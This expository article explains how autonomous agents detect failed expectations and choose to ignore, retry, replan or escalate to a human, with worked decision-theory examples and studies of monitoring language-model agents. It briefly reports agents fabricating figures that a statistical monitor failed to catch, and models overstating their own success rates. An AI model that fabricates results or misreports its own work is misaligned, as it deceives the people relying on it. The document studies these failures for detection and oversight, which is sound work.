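# How autonomous agents detect failed expectations and choose to ignore, retry, replan or ask a human for help

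## What a failed expectation is and what an agent can do about it

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that picks its own actions to pursue a goal that a person has set. Examples include a driverless car and a software assistant that books travel. Every such agent works from predictions, such as that the wheels will move the car forward or that the booking site will return a confirmation. Its designers may not have written these predictions down. When a prediction fails, what happens next depends on whether any part of the agent compares the prediction with the result, and on what the agent can do when the two disagree.

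*Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) and *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) describe the same two machines that made no such comparison. One was a driverless vehicle in the Grand Challenge, a desert race organized by the US defense research agency DARPA. It ran into a fence that its sensors could not detect, and because its software had no record of an obstacle, it kept trying to drive forward. The other was a satellite. Mission control commanded it to turn and look at an object away from Earth but left out the command to turn back. The turn also pointed its antenna away from Earth, so it could not receive any further commands.

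Neither account names the machines. The vehicle was probably Bob, a Chevrolet Tahoe that students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had converted for the 2004 race. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) records that at mile 1.3 of a 142-mile course, Caltech's vehicle went through a fence, tried to return to the road and could not get through again. According to *Random Walk*, a column in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, a lecturer followed the tracks the next morning. Bob had apparently swerved to avoid a large shadow, passed through the wire, driven beside the road for a couple of hundred yards and then turned back, straight into the wire between two posts. Neither account points to comparable records for the satellite story, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

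A simple check would have caught both problems. The vehicle could have compared the distance it had covered with the distance it should have covered, without needing a sensor for wire. For the satellite, a general rule that signals from Earth arrive often would have been enough to recognize the silence as odd. Noticing the problem would not have freed the vehicle or turned the satellite, and Anderson and Perlis call it only a first step.

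### Expectations, mismatches and faults

An expectation is an agent's checkable prediction about the outcome of an action or about its own performance. A mismatch, also called an anomaly or an expectation violation, is a difference between an expectation and what the agent observes. A fault is a real problem in the world, the agent or its plan. Mismatches and faults often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

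Suppose an office assistant program has to print an agenda before a ten o'clock meeting. It sends the job to the printer and expects paper in the tray within two minutes. If the tray is still empty after two minutes, there is a mismatch. If the printer has jammed, the mismatch is caused by a fault. If a colleague's long document is ahead in the queue and the agenda will still arrive in time, the program has a false alarm, which is a mismatch with no fault. If the paper arrives on time but every second page is blank, there is a missed fault, because the program checks only that the tray holds paper and doesn't report the problem.

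Anderson and colleagues argue that an agent should mainly monitor its own performance, because the world is too large and changeable to model in full, while the agent is small and its designers know what it should achieve. They reason that any change in the world that matters will affect the agent's performance. They acknowledge, however, that the agent will miss improvements in places it has learned to avoid, because those improvements don't cause its performance to drop.

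### Four responses and two fallbacks

The printing program has four main ways to respond to the empty tray. It can ignore the mismatch and continue with its current plan, for example by sending out the meeting reminder, without repairing anything. It can retry, which means repeating the same action for the same purpose, here by sending the same job to the same printer. It can replan, which means pursuing the same goal by different actions, for example by using the printer on the next floor. Or it can ask for help, also called escalating, by passing a question, a decision or the whole task to a human. This human is called the handler, and here it is the employee who wanted the agenda.

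The best response depends on the cause of the failure, which the agent cannot determine from the empty tray. Retrying works if the network dropped the first job but does nothing for a paper jam. If the first job was only slow, retrying produces two stacks of agendas, because printing is not idempotent (repeating an idempotent action has no further effect). The extra stack is a small nuisance, but duplicating a payment would be serious. Asking the employee avoids the guess but interrupts them, and it fails if they are already in the meeting.

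If none of the four responses will do, the program has two fallbacks. It can drop the goal of printing the agenda and turn to other work. It can also enter a safe state, where it can wait without harming itself or anything else. In this example, it would cancel its outstanding print jobs and wait. Anderson and colleagues thought in 2006 that an agent that could only reach a safe state and call for help with a problem it couldn't handle would often be a significant improvement on existing systems.

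### The metacognitive loop

Anderson and Perlis organized detection and response into a cycle of three stages, note, assess and guide, which they called the metacognitive loop. It is "metacognitive" because it concerns the agent's own reasoning and performance. An overseeing component runs the loop alongside the software that does the ordinary work. In their worked example, person B is waiting in a restaurant at noon for a lunch appointment with person A, who has not come.

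The first stage compares expectation with observation. The agent keeps its beliefs as logical sentences in a formalism called active logic, in which each step of inference takes one tick of a clock and the current time is itself a belief that changes with every tick. Suppose agent B expects to see A at 12:00. At that time, a rule converts the expectation into an ordinary belief that B sees A, while B's senses supply the belief that B does not. A second rule searches for any belief whose negation is also held, and it flags this pair. (The example runs at one tick a minute, so the pair is flagged at 12:03; real programs are far faster.) Noticing that something is wrong thus becomes a search for a direct contradiction, which takes little computation. An indirect contradiction goes undetected until further inference produces a direct one. This limitation is accepted because no general procedure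 can establish that a sufficiently expressive set of beliefs is consistent.

In the second stage the agent classifies the mismatch by comparing it with a stored list of anomaly types. Here it finds "missed appointment". Each type has a list of possible repairs, and the agent chooses one based on the time available and other factors. B takes the first entry and phones A. Both lists can change as the agent learns. If no type matches, the agent turns to general options: ask for help, use trial and error, put the matter on hold, give up or ignore the mismatch.

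"Missed appointment" describes a symptom and does not distinguish between possible causes. A may be ill, stuck in traffic or at the wrong restaurant. The label is deliberately broad because Anderson and Perlis hold that an agent can do better even when it cannot work out exactly what is wrong, provided that it notices a problem and has something sensible to try. However, the first repair on the list may not suit the actual cause.

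The third stage carries out the repair. This can be as simple as changing one belief, or it can mean starting an outside process such as a phone call, retraining part of the agent's software, or asking a person a question and waiting for the answer. The agent then monitors the repair as it would any other action, because it has expectations about the repair too. When it makes a phone call, for example, it expects A to pick up. One dialog system handles unanswered questions this way. It first repeats the question, then asks whether everything is all right, and finally stops expecting a reply.

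When an agent monitors its own repairs, a failed repair is another mismatch that calls for another repair. Nothing in the three stages ends this cycle, so the agent could keep making repairs forever without advancing its original goal. Anderson and Perlis address this by having the agent track its progress over time. The agent always has the current time among its beliefs, so it can expect a given goal to advance within a given period. If the goal doesn't advance in that period, this is itself a mismatch, and the agent must decide whether to abandon the goal, postpone it or seek help. Anderson and Perlis also want the loop to stay simple and fast, so that deliberation doesn't slow the agent down too much.

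It is harder to decide how long the agent should wait. The agent can adjust the waiting period to the importance of the goal, but the paper offers no formula for setting it. If the period is too short, the agent drops goals that one more attempt would have reached, and if it is too long, the agent behaves much like the vehicle at the fence.

### Older methods and what the loop adds

Machines checked their own plans decades before the loop existed. Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, recorded the conditions that each remaining part of its plan required. As it acted, its execution program compared those conditions with its model of the rooms around it. The program could skip a step that had become unnecessary, repeat one that had not worked, or call for a new plan. Engineers of spacecraft and aircraft developed a similar practice called fault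 detection, isolation and recovery. Software compares readings with their expected values, identifies the component responsible for a mismatch, and switches to a backup or puts the craft into a safe state. Much of this work depends on designers listing the likely faults in advance.

Caltech's next race vehicle, Alice, came one year after Bob and shows how much such a list can cover. Murray, Burdick and colleagues (2005), in *DARPA Technical Paper*, define a fault as a state in which the vehicle does not perform as intended. Their example of a failure to plan for is a vehicle pushing against a barbed-wire fence that its sensors cannot see. Alice carried a supervisory module that could take control and reverse in such situations.

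Alice still left the course after about nine miles. In *The Grand Challenge*, Stewart, who developed the supervisory module, attributes this to a broken laser range sensor combined with an error in the vehicle's position estimate, to which poor GPS signals had contributed. The estimate placed Alice on the course, so checking it against the course boundary would have found no mismatch. In *Distributed Mission and Contingency Management for the DARPA Urban Challenge*, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2008) mainly blame the module, which could not respond properly to certain combinations of faults and was difficult to verify because of its complexity.

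This fits Anderson and colleagues' complaint that building in every solution at the outset has failed repeatedly. The Caltech engineers drew a different lesson. For DARPA's 2007 race they still supplied every remedy themselves, but they divided recovery among many modules, each small enough to test thoroughly. A module tries its own remedies first. The one that plans Alice's path, for instance, may permit passing, reversing or driving closer to obstacles. If all of these fail, it reports the failure and the reason to the module above it and pauses. The higher module then replans, for instance by ordering a U-turn. This resembles asking for help, except that the request goes to another program.

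Anderson and Perlis call the comparison of performance with expectation "simple, and not especially novel." The new part, in their view, is an agent that can question the concepts it is using. They imagine a Mars rover that classified rocks with over 90 percent accuracy in a desert on Earth but labels nearly everything on Mars "unknown". The rover tests itself on rocks of known type and gets them all right. Its instruments work, so its categories may not suit Mars. With Earth 22 light-minutes away, it sorts the unknown samples into four groups before it sends the data home and asks for advice. Anderson and Perlis considered such a rover beyond the technology of the time.

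A second claim, made by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues in *The Metacognitive Loop*, is that an intelligent system needs only a finite set of strategies for handling anomalies. If so, one overseeing component could serve very different machines. Perlis and Cox (2012), in *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition*, describe attaching a prototype to search-and-rescue robots, Mars-style rovers, a simulated air traffic control system and a dialog system. They also state that the loop improved every type of system in which the group had implemented it. They give no measurements of this improvement, so the group's controlled tests on learning agents are better evidence.

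The wider aim is to give agents more freedom in how they respond to problems, but Anderson and colleagues point out that the loop's detections and interventions can both be wrong. A drastic response to a small change can leave an agent worse off than one that did nothing. They say the loop improves performance when D × V is greater than F × I, where D is the number of correct detections over some period, V is the average gain from responding to one, F is the number of false alarms over the same period, and I is the average loss from responding to one. This inequality does not include the computing time the loop uses.

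### Kinds of evidence

Research on these choices uses several kinds of evidence, each with limits. Theory can establish which response is best given certain losses and error rates, but not whether real agents face those losses. In a simulation, the experimenter knows exactly when a fault occurred, though the simulated world is usually far simpler than a real one. User studies show how people react to an agent's questions and mistakes, but mostly in short, staged tasks. Robot experiments include physical problems such as slipping wheels and noisy sensors, but they typically have few trials and use failures that the researchers chose. Benchmarks compare many software agents on identical tasks, but the results are useful only if the scoring rules are sound. Usage logs cover real work, but seldom show what would have happened had the agent responded differently. An incident report can prove that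 a failure is possible, but it provides little evidence of how common the failure is.

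## Theory of detection: telling a real fault from noise

An agent can notice a mismatch only where it has an expectation, so the form of its expectations limits the faults it can find. A logical postcondition is a statement that should be true once an action has finished, such as "the beacon is on". A numeric expectation gives a range, such as 6.7 to 7.3 units of fuel left. A time limit sets the latest moment for something to happen. An expected average level of performance covers many actions, and a series of actions can fall short of it even when each one looks acceptable.

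One agent can use several tests to detect a failed expectation. Anderson and colleagues built a simulated learner that collected rewards and registered a problem if a reward had an unexpected value, the wait for a reward reached three times the expected number of steps, or the average reward per step dropped to 85 percent of the expected level.

### How much of a plan to check

Designers must also choose how many conditions an agent checks at each step. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) compares the options for agents that follow a plan. The narrowest check covers the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next one. If the agent lights a beacon and an opponent switches it off after the agent has moved on to other actions, this check misses the change. The widest check compares everything the agent observes with everything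 it predicted. It detects that the beacon is off, but it also reports unexpected mud far from the agent's route.

There are two options in between. The agent can track the combined effects of its own actions so far, which would include the beacon but not the mud. It can also work backward from the goal and check only the conditions that the rest of the plan needs.

In *Computing Numeric Expectations for Cognitive Agents*, Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila apply these options to numbers. Their rover starts with 10 units of fuel and uses between 0.9 and 1.1 units per move, so after three moves it expects to have between 6.7 and 7.3 units. Calculating backward from the goal shows that it needs only 1.1 units to finish. A reading of 5 units would therefore be enough to complete the plan, but it would fall below the expected range, which means something is wasting fuel.

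They tested this in 200 simulated trials in which random damage could raise the rover's fuel use and random losses could drain a separate reserve for lighting beacons. Rovers that only worked backward from the goal used the most fuel, because they detected the damage only when it threatened the plan. Rovers that only tracked the effects of past actions failed in 27 percent of trials, because they tried to light beacons without enough fuel in the reserve. Rovers that did both avoided both problems.

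### Residuals and thresholds

A fixed range works when the designer knows how far a healthy reading can stray. Many readings have no firm limit, and large errors are just rarer than small ones. The usual approach is to calculate the residual, which is the observed value minus the predicted value, and to divide it by the standard deviation (σ) of the residual in normal operation:

z = (observed − predicted) / σ

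The agent reports a mismatch when the absolute value of z exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose a file transfer should take 50 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5. With a threshold of 3, a transfer of 58 seconds (z = 1.6) passes and one of 66 seconds (z = 3.2) raises an alarm. For several sensors at once, *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) uses rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the list of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix, which gives how much each residual varies and how much they vary together.

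If the noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, a threshold of 3 standard deviations produces a false alarm about once in 370 steps. Real noise often has more extreme values. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, warn that a designer who assumes normal noise may get far more false alarms than planned. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, but it guarantees only that no more than one reading in nine lies three or more standard deviations from the mean. To guarantee one in 370 for any such distribution, the threshold would have to be about 19 standard deviations. Renganathan and colleagues set thresholds with a generalized form of this inequality, and they point out that an attacker who stays below a higher threshold can do more damage.

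### Adding up small errors

A threshold treats each step separately, so a small error can persist for a long time without raising an alarm. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test for such drift, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Lorden (1971) and Moustakides (1986), whom *Many Steps into One* (2026) credits, later established that it is optimal: for a shift of known size, no test with equally rare false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. The test keeps a running total S:

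new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total, S, of how far each reading is from its expected value, measured in standard deviations (z). At every step, the test adds z to S and subtracts a constant k, but never lets S fall below zero. This stops ordinary noise from building up. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The designer usually sets k to half the shift that the test should catch quickly, also measured in standard deviations. A second total, which uses −z, catches downward drift.

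*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, works through an example with a normal mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth reading on, the mean is about 56.5. No reading goes beyond 65, so a threshold of 3 never raises an alarm. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the total climbs through 1.59, 2.99, 4.35 and 4.98 to 5.91, and the alarm comes at the fifth reading after the change. The chapter also gives the average number of steps before each test raises an alarm:

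| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Threshold of 3 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast, with fewer false alarms, but it is slightly slower to detect a large jump. Quality engineers therefore often run both tests. Both can miss a lasting shift smaller than k, because the cumulative sum subtracts k at each step, which is more than the shift adds on average.

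The chapter describes a variation that would suit an agent that has just attempted a repair. It starts S at h/2 instead of zero. The test then catches a remaining shift of one standard deviation in about 6 steps instead of 10, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 steps to 430.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies the cumulative sum to language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and reads their results. A small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts measurements of the agent's next step, including features of its text and its use of tools. The monitor scales the prediction errors by their normal size and adds them up. Depending on the set of runs, it caught 48 to 100 percent of those in which an agent got stuck in a loop, but at most 20 percent of those in which the agent received the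 wrong document.

When an agent made up a figure, the monitor's total stayed flat because the false figure changed none of the measurements. A logical postcondition worked better for these errors. Dubey wrote a program that recalculated each stated total from the figures the agent's tools had returned. In a direct comparison, this check caught 60 percent of failures with no false alarms in 63 sound runs, while the monitor caught 54 percent and flagged 17 percent of sound runs.

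### Why most alarms can be false

When faults are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's steps contain a fault, and its detector catches 95 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of sound steps. In 10,000 steps, the detector catches 95 of the 100 faults and raises 198 false alarms on the 9,900 sound steps. Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or about 32 percent, are correct.

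A 200-step task would produce about four false alarms and two real faults. If the agent asked its handler about every alarm, most of its questions would be unnecessary.

Catching more faults would barely help, because even if the detector caught all 100, only 34 percent of its alarms would be real faults. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent instead would raise that figure to 83 percent. A second check with the same error rates as the original detector, applied only to the steps that detector flagged, would raise it to 96 percent if the two checks made their mistakes independently, which they probably don't if they read the same sensor.

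Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely over time. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied a common way to monitor a language model that grades another system's output, which is to run a statistical test after every new observation. Each test had a 5 percent error rate on its own, but repeating it at every step raised a false alarm on 75 percent of data streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative treats the evidence as a bet. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by a factor at each step. If nothing is wrong, the factor averages at most 1, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the monitor checks. *E-valuator* (2025) applies this kind of sequential testing to language-model agents. It converts the scores of any verifier (a program that rates a run in progress) into alarms with a controlled false-alarm rate, which even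 well-calibrated scores don't guarantee by themselves.

### When monitoring pays

Whether false alarms matter depends on how the agent responds to them. In the condition D × V > F × I, Anderson and colleagues measure V, the average benefit of a correct detection, as the area between the curves of performance over time with and without the response. V is large when a fault would have reduced performance by a lot or for a long time. I, the average harm of an unnecessary response, is a similar area. It is larger if the agent discards everything it has learned than if it explores more for a while.

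In the example above, D (correct detections) is 95 and F (false alarms) is 198, so V must be at least 2.1 times I. If each correct detection saves ten minutes, the average false alarm must waste less than 4.8 minutes.

The condition compares a monitor with no monitor. To choose between two monitors, a designer would have to compare D × V − F × I for each. The averages can hide a rare false alarm that triggers a disastrous response. The four terms also may not be independent. For example, a handler who has dismissed several false alarms may react more slowly to a real one, which lowers V.

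Anderson and colleagues account for the cost of running the monitor with a longer formula, (P − F × I + D × V) × Q/R, where P is performance without the monitor, R is the resources used and Q is the value of performance relative to resources. In their example, a monitored system performs twice as well but uses ten times the resources, and a unit of performance is worth $1.00 while a unit of resources costs $0.10. They conclude that the monitored system is worth twice as much. However, Q is the same for both systems, so it cancels out when they are compared, and the unmonitored system still scores five times higher. Subtracting costs from benefits is simpler and gives $0.90 without the monitor and $1.00 with it.

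### Monitoring the agent or the world

Anderson and colleagues prefer self-monitoring but don't rule out watching the world. An agent has to observe the results of its actions, and after a mismatch it may need to look for particular evidence. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues provide some support for this selective approach. They report that agents that tracked only the effects of their own actions used fewer resources on sensing than agents that checked the whole state, and still reached all their goals.

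A self-monitoring agent can miss ordinary improvements. Suppose a delivery robot takes a detour around a closed corridor. If the corridor reopens, the robot will keep arriving on time by the longer route, so it will register no mismatch. Occasional exploration would reveal the shortcut, but Anderson and colleagues note that random actions can be disastrous in some environments.

Unmeasured harm is more serious. If the robot is judged only on punctuality, it can scratch every door it passes and still have a perfect record. Anderson and colleagues assume that designers know which performance variables to monitor, but a measure rarely covers everything that people care about. This happened with the made-up figures in Dubey's study, where the agents' behavior looked normal but their answers were wrong.

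Performance can also drop too late to give useful warning. A check on distance traveled would have detected the problem in time for the vehicle at the fence, but not for one at the edge of a cliff. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give a milder example from a strategy game, in which a player's plan depends on controlling a region, but the next action requires only that a unit be there. If an enemy enters, the player can lose control of the region while the unit is still in it. An agent that checks only individual actions will discover the loss later, after making moves it could have avoided. Self-monitoring therefore works best alongside checks on the outside conditions the plan relies on and on specific harms the performance measure omits.

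### One mismatch, several causes

Even a correct alarm gives little information about what went wrong. Suppose a vehicle tries to move forward and its position reading doesn't change. The action may have failed because of a broken motor. The world may have changed, with mud where the road used to be dry. The position sensor may be stuck while the vehicle moves normally. Or the expectation may be wrong, perhaps because it doesn't account for a steep hill that slows the vehicle to a crawl. All four can produce the same residual, but they need different repairs.

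Another observation can narrow the possible causes. If the wheels aren't turning, a motor fault is more likely than mud. If they are turning and a camera shows the scenery going past, the most likely cause is a faulty position sensor.

A reference that should never change is especially useful for finding a faulty sensor. In Li's study, the sensor is a language model that grades a product, and a drop in scores could mean either a worse product or a stricter grader. Li regularly gives the grader a fixed set of items that people have already scored. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so if their grades shift, the grader has changed. This method attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs where the grader's version had changed, and in 110 of 120 runs where stricter instructions had distorted the scores. If alarms for the product's scores and the fixed items occur close together,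 the method always attributes the change to the grader, so it can miss a real decline in the product.

Wrong expectations can make healthy runs look faulty. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one language model and used it on another, it flagged 75 percent of healthy runs because its baseline for normal behavior came from the first model. After recalibration on the second model, it could again tell healthy runs from failing ones.

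Without a decisive test, an agent can still estimate how likely each cause is. In *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, Cox and Perlis describe a version of the metacognitive loop that does this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with probabilities attached. The agent enters the signs it has observed, calculates the probability of each hidden failure, and uses those probabilities to choose the response with the highest expected utility. For example, suppose mud is three times as common as motor failure, and the wheels spin in 90 percent of mud cases but 10 percent of motor failures. If the wheels are spinning, the odds are 27 to 1 in favor of mud.

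The result of a repair is evidence too. *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* describes an agent that can change its hypothesis about the original problem when a solution fails. If reversing doesn't free the vehicle, mud becomes a less likely cause. But a network like this can only compare causes it already contains, and its conclusions depend on how accurate its probabilities are.

### How current AI systems estimate their own errors

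Much recent research on metacognition in AI is about finding mistakes in a model's output. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) describes four sources of warning: a separate model that predicts errors, disagreement among models that do the same task, a "critique" model that explains what seems wrong, and a check that the output is consistent with known rules.

These warnings don't have to be very precise. Shakarian cites a system for math problems in which fewer than half of the warnings were correct, yet overall accuracy reached 88 percent. Each warning only prompted a stronger model to attempt a correction, so a false alarm did little harm. Shakarian also points out that accurate detection may not improve the result, since knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't always reveal the right one.

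Asking a model how likely it is to succeed takes less computation, but the answers can be badly wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks with three leading models of early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced. Each model reviewed finished work by an agent built on the same model. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a success rate of 73 percent on average, but the true rate was 35 percent. The predicted and true rates were 77 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

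Confidence often fell as a run went on, but by about the same amount in successful and failed runs, so a drop would have been a poor signal for stopping a run early. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs brought its estimates closer to the true success rates. With the GPT model, though, the prompt lowered confidence almost equally for good and bad work, so the model was no better at telling them apart.

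Training can improve these estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small language model state its confidence c, between 0 and 1, at every step of a task. After the task, the model received a reward for each step of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On average, this reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success. In a text-based game of household tasks, the typical gap between confidence and actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

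Some of the apparent skill in such tests comes from simple clues. In two of three environments, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted the success of recorded runs about as well as the trained model, or better. Hathidara therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The trained model could predict from the first step which tasks were likely to fail, but it was much worse at detecting during a task whether the current attempt was going wrong. Its confidence would thus be more useful for deciding at the start whether to hand over a task than for noticing a failure partway through.

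## Theory of choice: which response is worth its cost

An agent that has estimated the likely causes of a mismatch can use them to compare its responses. The standard method in decision theory is to choose the response with the highest expected utility. For each response, the agent multiplies the probability of each cause by the value of the result if that cause is the true one, adds up these products, and subtracts the cost of responding:

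expected utility = Σ P(cause) × V(response, cause) − cost of the response

Someone has to put all the terms on one scale, for example by deciding how many minutes of a person's attention a finished task is worth. Some dialog systems learn to choose their replies by the same rule.

*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 1996) applies this kind of reasoning to broken devices. A troubleshooter can observe the device, repair a component, or change the configuration and see what happens. All three give evidence about the fault.

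### A worked example

Suppose a robot closes its gripper on an object, but the gripper's sensor reads empty. The reading may be false (probability 0.1), the object may have slipped (0.6), or something may be blocking it (0.3). Finishing the task earns 20 points. An unnoticed failure loses 10, while a failure that the robot notices wastes only the effort of the attempt.

Ignoring the report costs nothing but works only if the reading was false. A retry costs 1 and always works after a false reading, works 80 percent of the time after a slip, and never works if the object is blocked. Replanning, which here means approaching from another side, costs 4 and works in 70 percent of cases. Asking a person costs 10 and works in 95 percent.

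| Response | Chance of finishing | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 10% | 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10 | −7 |
| Retry | 58% | 0.58 × 20 − 1 | 10.6 |
| Replan | 70% | 0.7 × 20 − 4 | 10 |
| Ask | 95% | 0.95 × 20 − 10 | 9 |

Retrying is the best choice, even though it is less likely to work than replanning or asking, because its cost is so low. But its lead is small. If the chance of a slip were 0.55 and the chance of a blockage 0.35, retrying would be worth 9.8 and the robot should replan.

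A failed retry rules out a false reading and makes a slip less likely, so the chance that the object is blocked rises from 30 to 71 percent. Replanning is now the best option at 10, while another retry is worth only 3.6. A third retry would be worth 0.2. If replanning fails because there is no other route to the object, the robot should ask for help. These figures assume that each retry has the same 80 percent chance of working after a slip. If the object is greasy, the second attempt will probably slip too, so the robot should stop retrying sooner.

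The values in the table leave out what the robot could do after a response fails. If the robot can try another response, the sequence retry, replan, ask is worth about 15.9, and the sequence replan, retry, ask is worth about 14.3. Retrying first therefore has a larger advantage than the table shows.

Comparing every possible sequence soon becomes impractical, but there are shortcuts. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) summarizes a result by Heckerman and colleagues. If exactly one component is broken and repairs are the only actions, a greedy method that ranks repairs by their chance of working divided by their cost finds the best order. The gripper problem doesn't quite meet these conditions, since one response can deal with several causes, but the ranking still puts retrying first and asking last.

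### When repeating an action does harm

Now suppose the object is a tablet for a patient. If the empty reading is false, the gripper already holds the tablet, so a retry or a new plan would pick up a second one and deliver a double dose. That outcome counts as a harm of 50 points instead of a success. Retrying is now worth 0.48 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 3.6, and replanning is worth 0.63 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 − 4 = 3.6. Asking is still worth 9, so it becomes the best response.

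Even a small chance that a retry will do harm can make asking a human the best choice. If slips remain twice as common as blockages, asking is best once the chance of a false reading exceeds about 1.6 percent. When a detector looks for rare faults, the share of its alarms that are false is often much higher than that. A software agent faces the same problem when a payment request times out after the payment has gone through. If the agent had proof that a retry was safe, it could leave this harm out of the calculation.

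Checking before acting can also help. Suppose a camera can show whether the gripper is empty. In the original example, this information raises the value of the robot's best choice from 10.6 to 11, so looking is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.4. In the tablet example, it raises the value from 9 to 11, so looking is worthwhile at a cost of up to 2.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to decide when a language-model agent should ask its user a question. The agent lists what the user might want, estimates how likely each possibility is, and predicts how each answer would change its decision. It asks the question with the highest expected gain if that gain exceeds the burden on the user. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.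 The main alternative asked whenever confidence fell below a fixed threshold, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

An agent may notice a mismatch only after some harm has happened. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, distinguish recoverable violations of an agent's rules from unrecoverable ones. In their example of a recoverable violation, an agent tries to refund a customer who hasn't yet returned the goods, a monitor blocks the payment, and the agent replans by requesting confirmation of the return. Relying on stale data or skipping a confirmation is also usually recoverable. Unrecoverable violations include sending an email, disclosing private information and deleting data, which later steps cannot simply undo. For these cases, Barke and Murali recommend aborting, escalating or restarting. Restarting doesn't reverse the harm, but it can stop the agent from building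 on the mistake.

Because the two kinds of violation differ, an agent has reason to check more carefully before an irreversible action than after it. In the tablet example, the robot hasn't harmed anyone yet, but either of its easy repairs could have an effect it can't undo.

Irreversible harm also makes the probabilities difficult to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, but the agent has no information about which is which. Trial and error fails because the agent can't recover from a bad trial.

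Their solution is a mentor who shows the agent what to do when it asks. The agent asks in situations unlike any it has seen and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. They prove that such an agent can perform almost as well as its mentor in the long run while asking less and less often. The proof assumes, among other things, that lessons from one situation carry over to similar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without some restriction on the problem, any learning method either keeps asking constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

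The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. Over T steps, the bound on the agent's total shortfall grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions in which situations differ. To halve the bound on its average shortfall, the agent needs 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

### When to stop trying and ask

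The gripper robot learns whether an attempt worked before it chooses again, but an agent in the middle of a long task has to decide whether to continue without knowing how the task will end. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which each further step has a cost but brings new evidence. The agent is a small language model, the junior, which can hand its task to a larger model, the senior, while still writing its answer.

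The junior keeps a running estimate, B, of the probability that its finished answer will be correct. B starts at the junior's usual success rate. At each step, the system reads a signal, such as how unsure the junior is about the next word, and compares how common that signal was in past successes and past failures. Suppose B is 60 percent, or odds of 3 to 2. If the new signal is twice as common in failures as in successes, the odds fall to 3 to 4 and B falls to 43 percent. The system has to learn these frequencies from past runs because a model's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether it is right.

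To decide whether to hand over, the junior compares two costs. Let q be the senior's chance of being right, L the cost of a wrong answer, γ the cost of handing over, κ the cost of each further step by the junior, and n the number of steps left. Handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L on average, and finishing alone costs nκ + (1 − B)L. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

B < q − γ/L + nκ/L

In Shaikh's simulation, the senior is right 90 percent of the time. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for handing over, and 0.002 for each of the 40 steps. The threshold falls from 0.828 after the first step to 0.75 at the last.

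This one-step threshold ignores the option of taking another step and then deciding. To find the optimal threshold, which accounts for that option, the junior works backward from the last step, where the lower-cost choice is known for every value of B. At the step before, the junior compares the cost of handing over now with the cost of one more step plus the average cost of the best choice after it. Repeating this comparison back to the first step gives a threshold for every step.

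Shaikh proves that the best policy has this threshold form if the signals are independent once the outcome is fixed. In the simulation, the optimal threshold rises only from 0.02 to 0.08 before jumping to 0.75 at the last step. The penalty for another step is so small that the junior should wait for more evidence unless it is almost certain to fail. If the penalty is ten times larger, the threshold is close to 1 for the first half of the task, so the junior should hand over almost immediately.

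The simulation compared several policies on 40,000 tasks. The total cost in the table adds 1 for each wrong answer to the computing cost.

| Policy | Correct answers | Computing cost per task | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
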